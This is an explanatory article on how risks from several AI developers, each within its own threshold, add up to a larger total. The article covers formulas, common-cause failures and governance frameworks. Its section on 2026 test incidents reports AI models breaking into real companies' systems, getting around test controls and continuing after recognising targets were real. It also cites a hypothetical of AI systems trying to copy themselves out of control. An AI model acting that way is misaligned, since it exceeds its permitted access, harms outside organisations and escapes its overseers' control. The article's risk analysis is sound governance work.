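# Aggregate risk from several AI developers that each stay under a risk threshold

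## What a risk threshold is and what it covers

In AI governance, aggregate risk is the risk that society bears from all AI developers together over a stated period. A developer here is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Many developers have published policies for testing new models for dangerous abilities and deciding whether they are safe enough to release. Developers mostly set the limits in these policies themselves, and each applies its limits to its own models.

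Suppose that ten developers each accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that their models help someone start a deadly epidemic. Each developer's own risk is small, but the public is exposed to all ten. If the ten chances are independent, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 1 in 100 per year. If the public would have accepted no more than 1 in 500, the total risk is five times that limit, even though every developer stayed within its own. These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise with others.

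### Thresholds for risk, capability and compute

Much of the vocabulary of risk thresholds comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies it to AI and distinguishes three kinds of threshold that policy documents often conflate. The paper defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. US aviation regulators hold that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These limits apply to each flight-hour or plant-year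 and don't restrict how many hours airlines fly or how many plants operate.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, and it doesn't specify a probability of harm. Developers use capability thresholds because they can test what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. A compute threshold is a cruder measure, based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

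They advise developers to choose a risk threshold first and derive the capability threshold from it. A risk model links the two by mapping the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. In their biological example, the ability to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon leads to deaths, economic damage and disruption of society. The developer sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk along those paths would exceed the risk threshold if nobody added safeguards.

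As a made-up example, suppose the risk threshold is an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose also that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model that only answers textbook questions does not change that chance. A model that can coach a novice through acquiring and growing a pathogen raises it to, say, 5 in 100,000. The added risk is then ten times 4 in 100,000, or 4 in 10,000 per year, which is four times the threshold. The capability threshold should therefore be set below that level of coaching.

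A developer whose model exceeds the risk threshold needs safeguards before release. If the safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting the model's help, the added risk falls to 0.4 in 10,000, which is within the threshold. The risk that remains after safeguards are counted is called the residual risk.

That calculation covers only one model. Suppose ten developers release equally capable models with equally good safeguards, the safeguards fail independently, and each group tries all ten models. About 65% of the groups would then get help from at least one model, and the added risk would be roughly 2.6 in 10,000. This combined risk exceeds the threshold, even though each model passed its own test against it.

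Aggregate risk is hard for outsiders to see once developers have converted their risk thresholds into capability thresholds. An outsider could combine ten developers' probabilities of harm, given some assumptions about how they relate, but not ten findings that a model cannot yet coach a novice through a dangerous task. In many cases, developers may never have estimated a probability. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely this was.

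### The scope of a threshold

A risk threshold is incomplete until somebody specifies which risks count towards it. Koessler and colleagues list the choices. One is the type of harm, since a limit on deaths from biological attacks does not cover deaths from cyberattacks on power grids. Another is the time period. Twelve months would suit a developer's business cycle but could exclude deaths from a biological weapon, which may take several years to develop. A third is the territory. US nuclear regulators assess the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, but AI developers sell their services worldwide and may need a limit with no geographic boundary. A threshold also needs a rule about causation. For example, a developer might count harm done by its users, including malicious ones, but not harm to workers whose jobs disappear.

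A risk threshold can apply to one model, to everything one developer does, or to all developers at once. A developer limit applies to a single developer's activities, and a total limit is the highest acceptable aggregate risk across all developers.

All else equal, a threshold with a narrower scope has to be stricter, because it covers only part of the whole risk. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, used to set separate limits for three hazards to the public: falling debris, the release of toxic substances, and the blast wave that an explosion sends over a distance. Each hazard had a limit of 30 in a million, measured in expected casualties per launch, which is the average number of casualties if the same launch took place many times. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced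 the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined.

The FAA's new limit barely changed the total risk allowed per launch. The old rule set three separate limits of 30 in a million, which add up to 90 in a million, and the new rule sets a single overall limit of 100 in a million. The new number looks more than three times as lax only if its scope is ignored. If the FAA had kept three separate limits and raised each to 100 in a million, a launch could have carried three times the intended risk and still complied with all three.

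The only real loosening of the limit came from rounding. The FAA states the limit to one significant figure, so a launch with an estimate of up to 149 in a million passes. ACTA, a company that had built its own tool for analysing launch risk, objected that this put the effective limit 50% above the practice of the US Air Force and NASA. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. For one SpaceX mission, two methods it considered equally valid had produced failure probabilities about 40% apart. The FAA took this view even though it could draw on thousands of past launches, far more than anyone has for AI catastrophes.

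The combined limit was still in force in August 2026. The *Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations cap expected casualties among the general public at 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any single member of the public at one in a million per launch. The individual limit now also covers the three hazards together, whereas in 2016 it still applied to each hazard separately for rockets that fly only once.

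But the FAA combined only hazards, not launches or operators. If ten operators each fly ten rockets a year at the limit, the public faces 0.01 expected casualties a year. If they each fly a hundred, it faces 0.1, and still no operator has broken the rule. The FAA can respond to such growth because it undertook to review the limit periodically, considering the number of launches and reentries among other things. For launches, at least, a single public body licenses every operator and can tighten the limit for all of them.

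### What frontier safety frameworks limit

Developers' own policies are called frontier safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest developers, surveyed its members' frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one by June 2025. The frameworks typically set a capability threshold. If a model crossed it, the developer then judged whether the model was safe enough to deploy or train further with its safeguards in place, which amounts to a limit on residual risk.

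These limits were stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI assessed whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. Amazon asked whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". Meta sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk according to how far each model, as Meta planned to release it, could enable a catastrophe. Two developers could apply any one of these tests in good faith and accept very different chances of disaster.

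Each test applied to a model, usually in a particular planned deployment. The Frontier Model Forum describes no limit on the industry's total risk. It does recognise the problem, at least for developers who count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. It warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases, each within the limit, add up to a large one.

Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 survey is a snapshot. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and the changes bear directly on scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, states that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on the actions of many developers. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other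 frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic dropped that approach because, it says, the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards.

The current policy has two parts that cover more than a single model. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months. It covers all the models that Anthropic has released to the public, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic describes these reports, on the page listing the policy's versions, as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, but the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, express likelihood in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". Widening the scope from one model to one developer is progress, but it still leaves out other developers' models.

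The other part is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which come closest to a limit on total risk. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through its products or through theft of the model. Each developer would have to meet this standard separately, so ten developers could each satisfy it with a strong argument that their own contribution is insignificant. The recommendation gives no figure for "significantly" or for the combined risk. Anthropic also states that it cannot commit unilaterally to following the recommendations.

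Developers sometimes do more than their frameworks require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Such a pause limits the risk one developer adds but doesn't cap the total risk, which also depends on what the other developers do in the meantime.

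### The argument in premises

The concern about aggregate risk can be written as an argument with four premises.

1. Each developer keeps the risk from its own activities within its developer limit.
2. Developers set those limits without counting how many other developers would run similar risks.
3. The risks combine, because they fall on the same public in the same period.
4. The combined risk can exceed the total limit.

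It follows that the public can bear an unacceptable risk while every developer complies with its own limit.

The argument generously assumes that every developer stays under its limit. An outsider cannot check whether a developer has met a limit that contains no number, and if a developer breaks its limit, the total risk is higher than the argument supposes. The 2025 frameworks provide good evidence that developers set their limits without accounting for one another. Anthropic's current policy is a partial exception because it discusses the other developers at length, though it gives no figure for them.

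Whether the risks combine, and how strongly, is less obvious than the opening example suggested. Ten models that would all help the same few people do the same harm add less risk than ten models that each open a separate route to disaster. A flaw shared by all ten would change the total again. The last premise also assumes a limit on total risk, which somebody has to choose. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and no developer could set a threshold for the whole industry.

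## How separate risks combine into a total

Aggregate risk depends on how many developers there are, how much risk each one runs and how those risks are related. In an example with invented numbers, each developer is allowed at most a 1% chance per year that its models cause a catastrophe, and the limit for all developers combined is 2% a year. Each developer's residual risk is 0.9% a year, so all of them comply with their individual limits.

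### The combination formula

The chance of at least one catastrophe is easiest to find by starting from the chance of none. A developer with risk r1 gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − r1. If the risks are independent, so that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply. The chance that all n developers get through the year is (1 − r1)(1 − r2)…(1 − rn), and the chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

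1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)…(1 − rn)

If two developers each pose a 0.9% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of a year without one is 0.991 × 0.991, or 98.2%, so the total risk is 1.8%.

| Developers, each at 0.9% a year | Plain sum of the risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 8.6% |

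The third developer takes the total past the 2% limit. With ten developers the total is more than four times the limit.

The total stays close to the plain sum because two catastrophes rarely happen in the same year. For two developers, the formula expands to r1 + r2 − r1r2. The last term is the chance that both catastrophes happen, which the plain sum counts twice. At 0.9% each, that chance is about 1 in 12,000. Five developers form ten pairs, so the correction is only about 0.08 percentage points.

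The plain sum is a good approximation as long as the sum itself, and not just each separate risk, is small. The error is at most half the square of the sum, or 0.1 percentage points when the sum is 4.5% and about 10 points when it is 45%.

Risk models for AI already use this formula at a lower level, for the alternative routes open to a single attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common thresholds for several developers and applies the formula to an attacker who can enter a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. When several steps must all succeed, their probabilities multiply instead, so each extra step makes success less likely. In a biological attack, for example, the attacker has to plan the attack, acquire a pathogen and then spread it. But the attacker could acquire the pathogen by synthesising it, taking it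 from a culture collection or isolating it from the environment, and a model that includes only one of these routes understates the chance of success.

The total risk is the chance of a catastrophe at one or more developers, so each additional developer can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

Developers' risks may not be independent, since one flaw could make several developers' safeguards fail together. But we can calculate lower and upper bounds on the total even without knowing how the risks are related.

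The total risk is the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year. It is at least as large as the risk from the riskiest developer, because every year in which that developer causes a catastrophe counts toward the total. It is at most the sum of all the developers' risks, because the sum counts every catastrophic year at least once, and counts a year with two catastrophes twice. For five developers at 0.9% each, the total therefore lies between 0.9% and 4.5%.

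The total can be as low as 0.9%, if the five catastrophes always happen in the same years, or as high as 4.5%, if no two ever do. The figure for independent risks, 4.4%, is close to the maximum because independent catastrophes rarely coincide. Dependence could therefore cut the chance of at least one catastrophe to about a fifth of the independent figure, but could hardly raise it. The objection that the formula ignores common causes is usually an argument for a lower total on this measure.

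An outsider who knows only the developers' figures can sometimes use these bounds to tell whether the total risk is within the 2% limit. Two developers at 0.9% each cannot exceed it however their risks are related, because the sum is only 1.8%. With three such developers, the total could be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.7%, so the outsider would also need to know something about how the risks depend on each other.

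The sum of the developers' figures is a ceiling on the total risk only if every possible catastrophe is counted in at least one of them. An attacker might get half of a method from one developer's model and the other half from another's. If both developers considered only what their own model could do alone, neither counted this attack, and the true total could be higher than the sum.

### Chance of an event, number of events and amount of harm

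So far, "total risk" has meant the chance of at least one catastrophe. People also use the phrase to mean the expected number of catastrophes or the expected harm, and these behave differently.

If there are 1,000 equally likely versions of the coming year, and each of the five developers has a catastrophe in nine of them, there are 45 catastrophes in total. Dependence between the developers' risks affects how these 45 are spread over the 1,000 versions.

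| How the catastrophes fall | Years with at least one | Chance of at least one | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five always in the same years | 9 | 0.9% | 0.045 |
| Independently | about 44 | 4.4% | 0.045 |
| Never two in the same year | 45 | 4.5% | 0.045 |

The expected number of catastrophes per year is the average over all 1,000 years, so it is 45 divided by 1,000 in every row. It exactly equals the sum of the five risks, whether or not they are independent. If each catastrophe kills 100,000 people, the expected harm in every row is 4,500 deaths a year. If catastrophes differ in severity, each developer's expected harm is its probability of causing a catastrophe multiplied by the expected death toll of that catastrophe, and the total is the sum across developers.

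This addition works only if the losses add up. A second attack on a power grid that is already down may do little further damage, while two epidemics at once could overwhelm hospitals and kill more than twice as many people as one. Each loss must also be counted only once. Anterola and colleagues point out that stolen passwords can be the first stage of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A model that counts the full loss under both password theft and ransomware will overstate the total.

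For catastrophes that can recur, such as epidemics or large cyberattacks, the expected number and the expected harm are better measures than the chance of at least one, which counts five epidemics the same as one. In the table, the chance of any catastrophe is lowest in the arrangement where five always happen together.

For a catastrophe that cannot recur, such as human extinction, the right measure is the chance that it happens at all, rather than the expected number of events. Over a single year, the two are almost equal for independent risks. Over several decades, the expected number can exceed one, so it cannot be used as the chance of extinction.

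Anterola and colleagues measure the risk of cyberattacks as expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then subtract the damage that would occur without AI and add up the differences. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, they estimate $67.9 billion of added harm a year if the public has access. This figure is illustrative. It scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the authors chose most of the other inputs by judgement. It also leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI.

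About 73% of the $67.9 billion in expected harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, which cause many small losses. We can therefore infer little from the total about the chance of a single disaster, except an upper limit. If AI added $1 trillion of harm in more than 6.8% of years, those years alone would push the average above $67.9 billion, but the average could also be $67.9 billion without any trillion-dollar years.

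Expected harm adds up across models, so several models that each meet a harm target can together exceed it. On the same illustrative numbers, a developer would have to cut misuse of its model to about 1.5% of the level under public access to bring the added harm down to $1 billion a year. If five developers each did this, and their models helped different attackers, the total added harm would be $5 billion a year.

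Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries more often limit deaths with several pairs of likelihood and severity than with a single expected value. Such a limit might allow, in an invented example, one accident in 100 years that kills at least 100 people, but only one in 10,000 years that kills at least 10,000. Expected frequencies add up separately at each level of severity, so five developers that each just met both limits would together expose the public to five times the permitted frequency at both levels.

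### Accumulation over years, models and releases

The formula gives the same result for ten developers in one year as for one developer over ten years. Five developers over ten years run fifty yearly risks, and at 0.9% each the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991^50, or about 36%. Adding the risks gives 45%, which is much too high. If the developers' combined risk were exactly at the total limit of 2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 18%. Few people may be willing to accept that risk, even if the yearly limit sounds strict.

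These ten-year figures assume that nobody learns anything during the decade. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify deploying an AI system, criticises the formula for this. The paper first applies it to many AI subsystems, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and calls this model naive. A developer that caught one system trying to copy itself out of the company's control would probably watch all similar systems more closely, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

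Suppose a developer runs five AI systems that each make one attempt to cause a catastrophe, one after another, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the developer keeps the systems running after failed attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 41%. If it notices the first failure and immediately switches off every system, only the first attempt matters and the chance is 10%. The paper considers an extreme version of this policy, in which a developer withdraws all its systems until it has made the case for their safety again.

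Such a policy protects against other developers' systems only if those developers hear of the failure and act on it. If the five attempts happened at five different developers, and each responded only to failures among its own systems, the chance would again be 41%.

Risk also adds up across a single developer's models. Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to setting thresholds for severe risks posed by "a model or system". A limit of this kind doesn't cap a developer's total yearly risk, because it doesn't restrict the number of models. The 1% limit in the running example is meant for the whole industry. If it applied to each model instead, a developer could offer three compliant models at 0.9% each and run a total risk of 2.7% a year.

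Three models is a realistic number. Anterola and colleagues compare the hacking ability of models including three that Anthropic released within six months: Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April 2026.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. If regulators applied a fixed risk limit to each model above that threshold, the total permitted risk would grow more than fivefold in under four years. The actual risk would grow less, because many of the models counted would be old or far from the frontier by then.

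The forecast is steadier for models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models of this kind a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Fifteen models, each with an independent risk of 0.9% a year, would carry a combined risk of about 13% a year. The combined risk would be about 5% with six models and 27% with 35.

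How much new releases add to the total risk depends on whether the limit applies to a year of service or to a release. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026), the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language models' performance, had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A developer that released a model every seven weeks and withdrew the previous one each time would have only one model in use at a time. If every model carried a risk of 0.9% per year of service, the developer's risk would stay at 0.9% a year. If every release instead carried a one-off risk of 0.9%, for instance because attackers might break its new safeguards before the developer could repair them, seven releases in a year would add up to a risk of 6.1%.

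A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have kept a copy. Suppose a developer publishes one such model at the start of each year, and each model adds a 0.9% risk of catastrophe for every year it remains available. In the tenth year, ten models are in circulation and the risk for that year is 8.6%. Over the decade, the chance of a catastrophe is 39%, compared with 8.6% for a developer that kept only its newest model in service. These figures assume that old models keep adding risk of their own, which they may not do if newer ones offer attackers everything the old ones did.

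### Whether the limits refer to the same harm

The running example uses "catastrophe" for what every developer limits, but real limits differ in what they count. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That assessment found no developer that expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and could not determine what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept.

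Two developers' risk limits can be added together only for incidents that both limits cover. Suppose developer A limits its chance of causing an incident with more than 50 deaths to 1% a year, and developer B limits its chance of causing one with more than 5,000 deaths to 1% a year. The chance that either causes an incident with more than 5,000 deaths is then at most 2% a year, since A's limit covers those incidents too. But the two limits don't cap the chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths, because B has no limit on incidents that kill between 50 and 5,000 people.

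Yearly totals are similarly hard to compare with thresholds for single incidents. The $67.9 billion estimate for cyberattacks covers many incidents over a year, while the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare the two only as orders of magnitude and warn that a yearly total above $1 billion doesn't mean that any one incident would meet the legal definition.

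Risk thresholds can't be added together if they measure different things, even when they cover the same danger. Anterola and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks as based on added expected harm, whereas OpenAI's is based on capability. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February 2026. The difference mattered that April, when two models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework requires for high capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

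Even when harms are of different types, we can calculate the chance that at least one of them happens. If one developer runs a 0.9% risk of causing an epidemic and another runs a 0.9% risk of disabling a power grid, the chance of at least one of these is about 1.8%. That figure can be compared with a limit on all catastrophes together, but a limit on epidemics still has to be compared with 0.9%. Separate total limits for each type of harm add up, as the FAA's three hazard limits did. If four independent types of catastrophe are each limited to 2% a year, the combined risk can reach 7.8% a year.

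Adding different types of expected harm requires a common unit. Koessler and colleagues suggest expected deaths or dollars, which would let a developer set its limits for cyberattacks and biological attacks at the same level. Converting between the two means putting a price on a life. An expected 100 deaths a year would count as $1 billion in damage at $10 million per life, but as $500 million at $5 million per life. Anterola and colleagues keep deaths as the unit for biological attacks to avoid relying on such a contestable figure.

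Regulators of toxic chemicals add risks together by making simplifying assumptions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Total Cancer Risk* gives a formula that adds the risks from all the carcinogens a person is exposed to. The agency states that the formula assumes the substances affect the same organ and ignores the possibility that they strengthen or weaken each other's effects. It can add these risks because each is a lifetime chance of getting cancer. A total for AI would have to cover a much wider range of harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list economic losses from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, damage to public trust and violations of rights, and observe that these may have no common measure. They find that developers' frameworks mostly treat each risk separately and often have no explicit rule for combining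 them. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable however small its other risks are.

Some harms do not occur as countable events. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes harms to society that build up over a long time among intolerable risks. If people gradually lose the ability to tell true reports from fabricated ones, the catastrophe has no specific date, so a yearly chance of at least one event cannot describe it. A total limit could still cover the amount of such harm if somebody found a way to measure it and each developer's contribution.

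## When developers' risks depend on one another

The 4.4% total for five developers in the running example assumes that their risks are independent. In practice, developers hire the same contractors, build on the same software and compete for the same customers. Their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or browsing the web, can also affect one another. These links can make the total well below 4.4% or higher than the sum of the five risks.

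### Common causes

A single flaw or event, called a common cause, can make several developers' safeguards fail together. If all five developers screen requests with a filter from the same supplier, an attacker who gets past it at one developer can probably get past it at the other four.

Suppose half of each developer's 0.9% annual risk comes from one shared flaw and the other half from its own faults. Each year, the shared flaw has a 0.45% chance of causing a catastrophe at all five developers, and each developer has a separate 0.45% chance of a catastrophe from its own faults. For these six independent risks, the combination formula gives 1 − 0.9955^6, or about a 2.7% chance of at least one catastrophe.

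| Share of each developer's risk that comes from the shared flaw | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance that all five fail together | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | under 1 in 10 billion | 0.045 |
| Half | 2.7% | 0.45% | 0.045 |
| All | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.045 |

The chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 2.7% because part of the five developers' risk now comes from a single source, but it still exceeds the 2% limit. The shared flaw would have to account for about 70% of each developer's risk to bring the total down to 2%. Sharing the flaw also raises the chance that all five fail in the same year, to about 1 in 220.

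Whether shared risk leaves the public better off depends on how much harm five simultaneous catastrophes do. If they do five times the harm of one, expected harm is the same in every row. But suppose one catastrophe kills 100,000 people, while five at once overwhelm the hospitals and kill a million. Five developers with independent risks would then cause about 4,500 expected deaths a year. With half the risk shared, separate catastrophes would account for 2,250 expected deaths a year and the joint one for 4,500, a total of 6,750. That is 50% more than with independent risks, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40% lower.

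Economists studied this trade-off in banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Beale and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, modelled how banks spread their money over different assets. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by diversifying. But if many banks diversify in the same way, they hold similar assets and can all fail at once. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the resulting dilemma for regulators, who may make the financial system more dangerous by making individual banks safer.

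In an invented example, there are two banks and two assets. Each year, each asset has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of an extreme loss, independently of the other asset. A bank with all its money in one asset fails after either kind of loss. A bank with half its money in each asset survives one moderate loss but fails if either asset has an extreme loss or both have moderate losses.

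| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Each bank has more than halved its own risk, but the chance that both fail has more than quadrupled. Beale and colleagues see a conflict because they give more weight to avoiding multiple failures. A regulator who cares only about individual failures would welcome the change.

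Developers face a similar choice when one safeguard is better than the rest. Suppose all five replace their own safeguards with a shared one that has a 0.5% chance each year of failing for everyone at once. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 4.4% to 0.5%. Expected harm also falls, unless five simultaneous catastrophes do more than nine times the damage of one. The shared safeguard is clearly better for human extinction, which can happen only once. The answer is less obvious for attacks on power grids, because a region recovers with help from its neighbours and may get none if they have also lost power.

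### Evidence that developers share weaknesses

Developers train their models by similar methods on similar data, and the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, so that two models don't count as similar merely because both are accurate. Agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. The finding about accuracy matters more for aggregate risk, because it suggests that the errors of rival developers' models become more similar as the models improve.

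The overlap was also large in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result. Some of the correlation may come from events so surprising that any sensible forecaster would have missed them.

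In the running example, sharing half the risk produces a correlation of about 0.5 between any two developers' failures. If the correlation were 0.77, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1.7%, which is within the limit, and the chance of all five developers failing would be about 0.7%. But forecasting errors are weak evidence about catastrophes, which usually also require a failure of monitoring, security or staff judgement. Those may differ more between developers than their models do.

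Shared suppliers are a more concrete source of common failures. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that two waves of self-spreading malware infected widely used software packages in May and June 2026. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages with a combined total of over 518 million downloads. OpenAI confirmed that the malware compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited set of login credentials. The second wave led GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to disable 73 of Microsoft's repositories. The reported damage at OpenAI was small, but developers who install the same packages are exposed to the same attack at the same time.

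### The test incidents of 2026

Over seven weeks between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. All four had used the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models for hacking ability before their release, though the incidents at first looked like separate failures. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models* describes Irregular as an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees.

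*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

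OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered a real site with the same name as a fictional target. Meta reported that a model had exploited a weakness in an outside service after a configuration error gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

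Other incidents that year had different causes. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls on the company's internal tests and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

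| Developer | Who ran the test | Disclosed | Part of the Irregular fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | 21 July | No |
| Anthropic | Irregular | 30 July | Yes |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5) | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | No |
| Meta | Irregular | 5 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Irregular | by 7 August | Yes |
| Google | Irregular | 18 September | Yes |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue, which it says originated in a single test scenario, the one with the matching name. Anthropic, however, describes three scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. The two accounts are consistent only if the shared fault was the open internet connection rather than the name. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to missing isolation controls, according to Bloomberg's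 *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the pattern that alarmed people was largely one problem at one contractor. That is a fair reading of why the models got out, and it changes what the incidents imply about aggregate risk. If each of the four developers had an independent 5% chance of such an incident in a given half-year, the chance of all four having one in that half-year would be 1 in 160,000. Because they shared a contractor, one mistake was enough to affect all four. The incidents are still evidence about the models, because some models continued after recognising that a target was real.

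When developers share a fault, one repair fixes it for all of them. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Lahav says the repair took less than a day. But Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them before the review. Outsiders had less information. In early August, six weeks before Google's disclosure, Irregular declined to tell Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) whether the fault had affected other clients.

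Changing contractors would not remove the danger of faulty tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff during a test involving another outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs. But using several evaluators makes it less likely that one mistake will affect every developer at once.

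### Substitution

Substitution occurs when someone who cannot get help from one model gets it from another. It matters most for misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. A malicious user needs help from only one model and can choose the least protected one that is good enough for the purpose.

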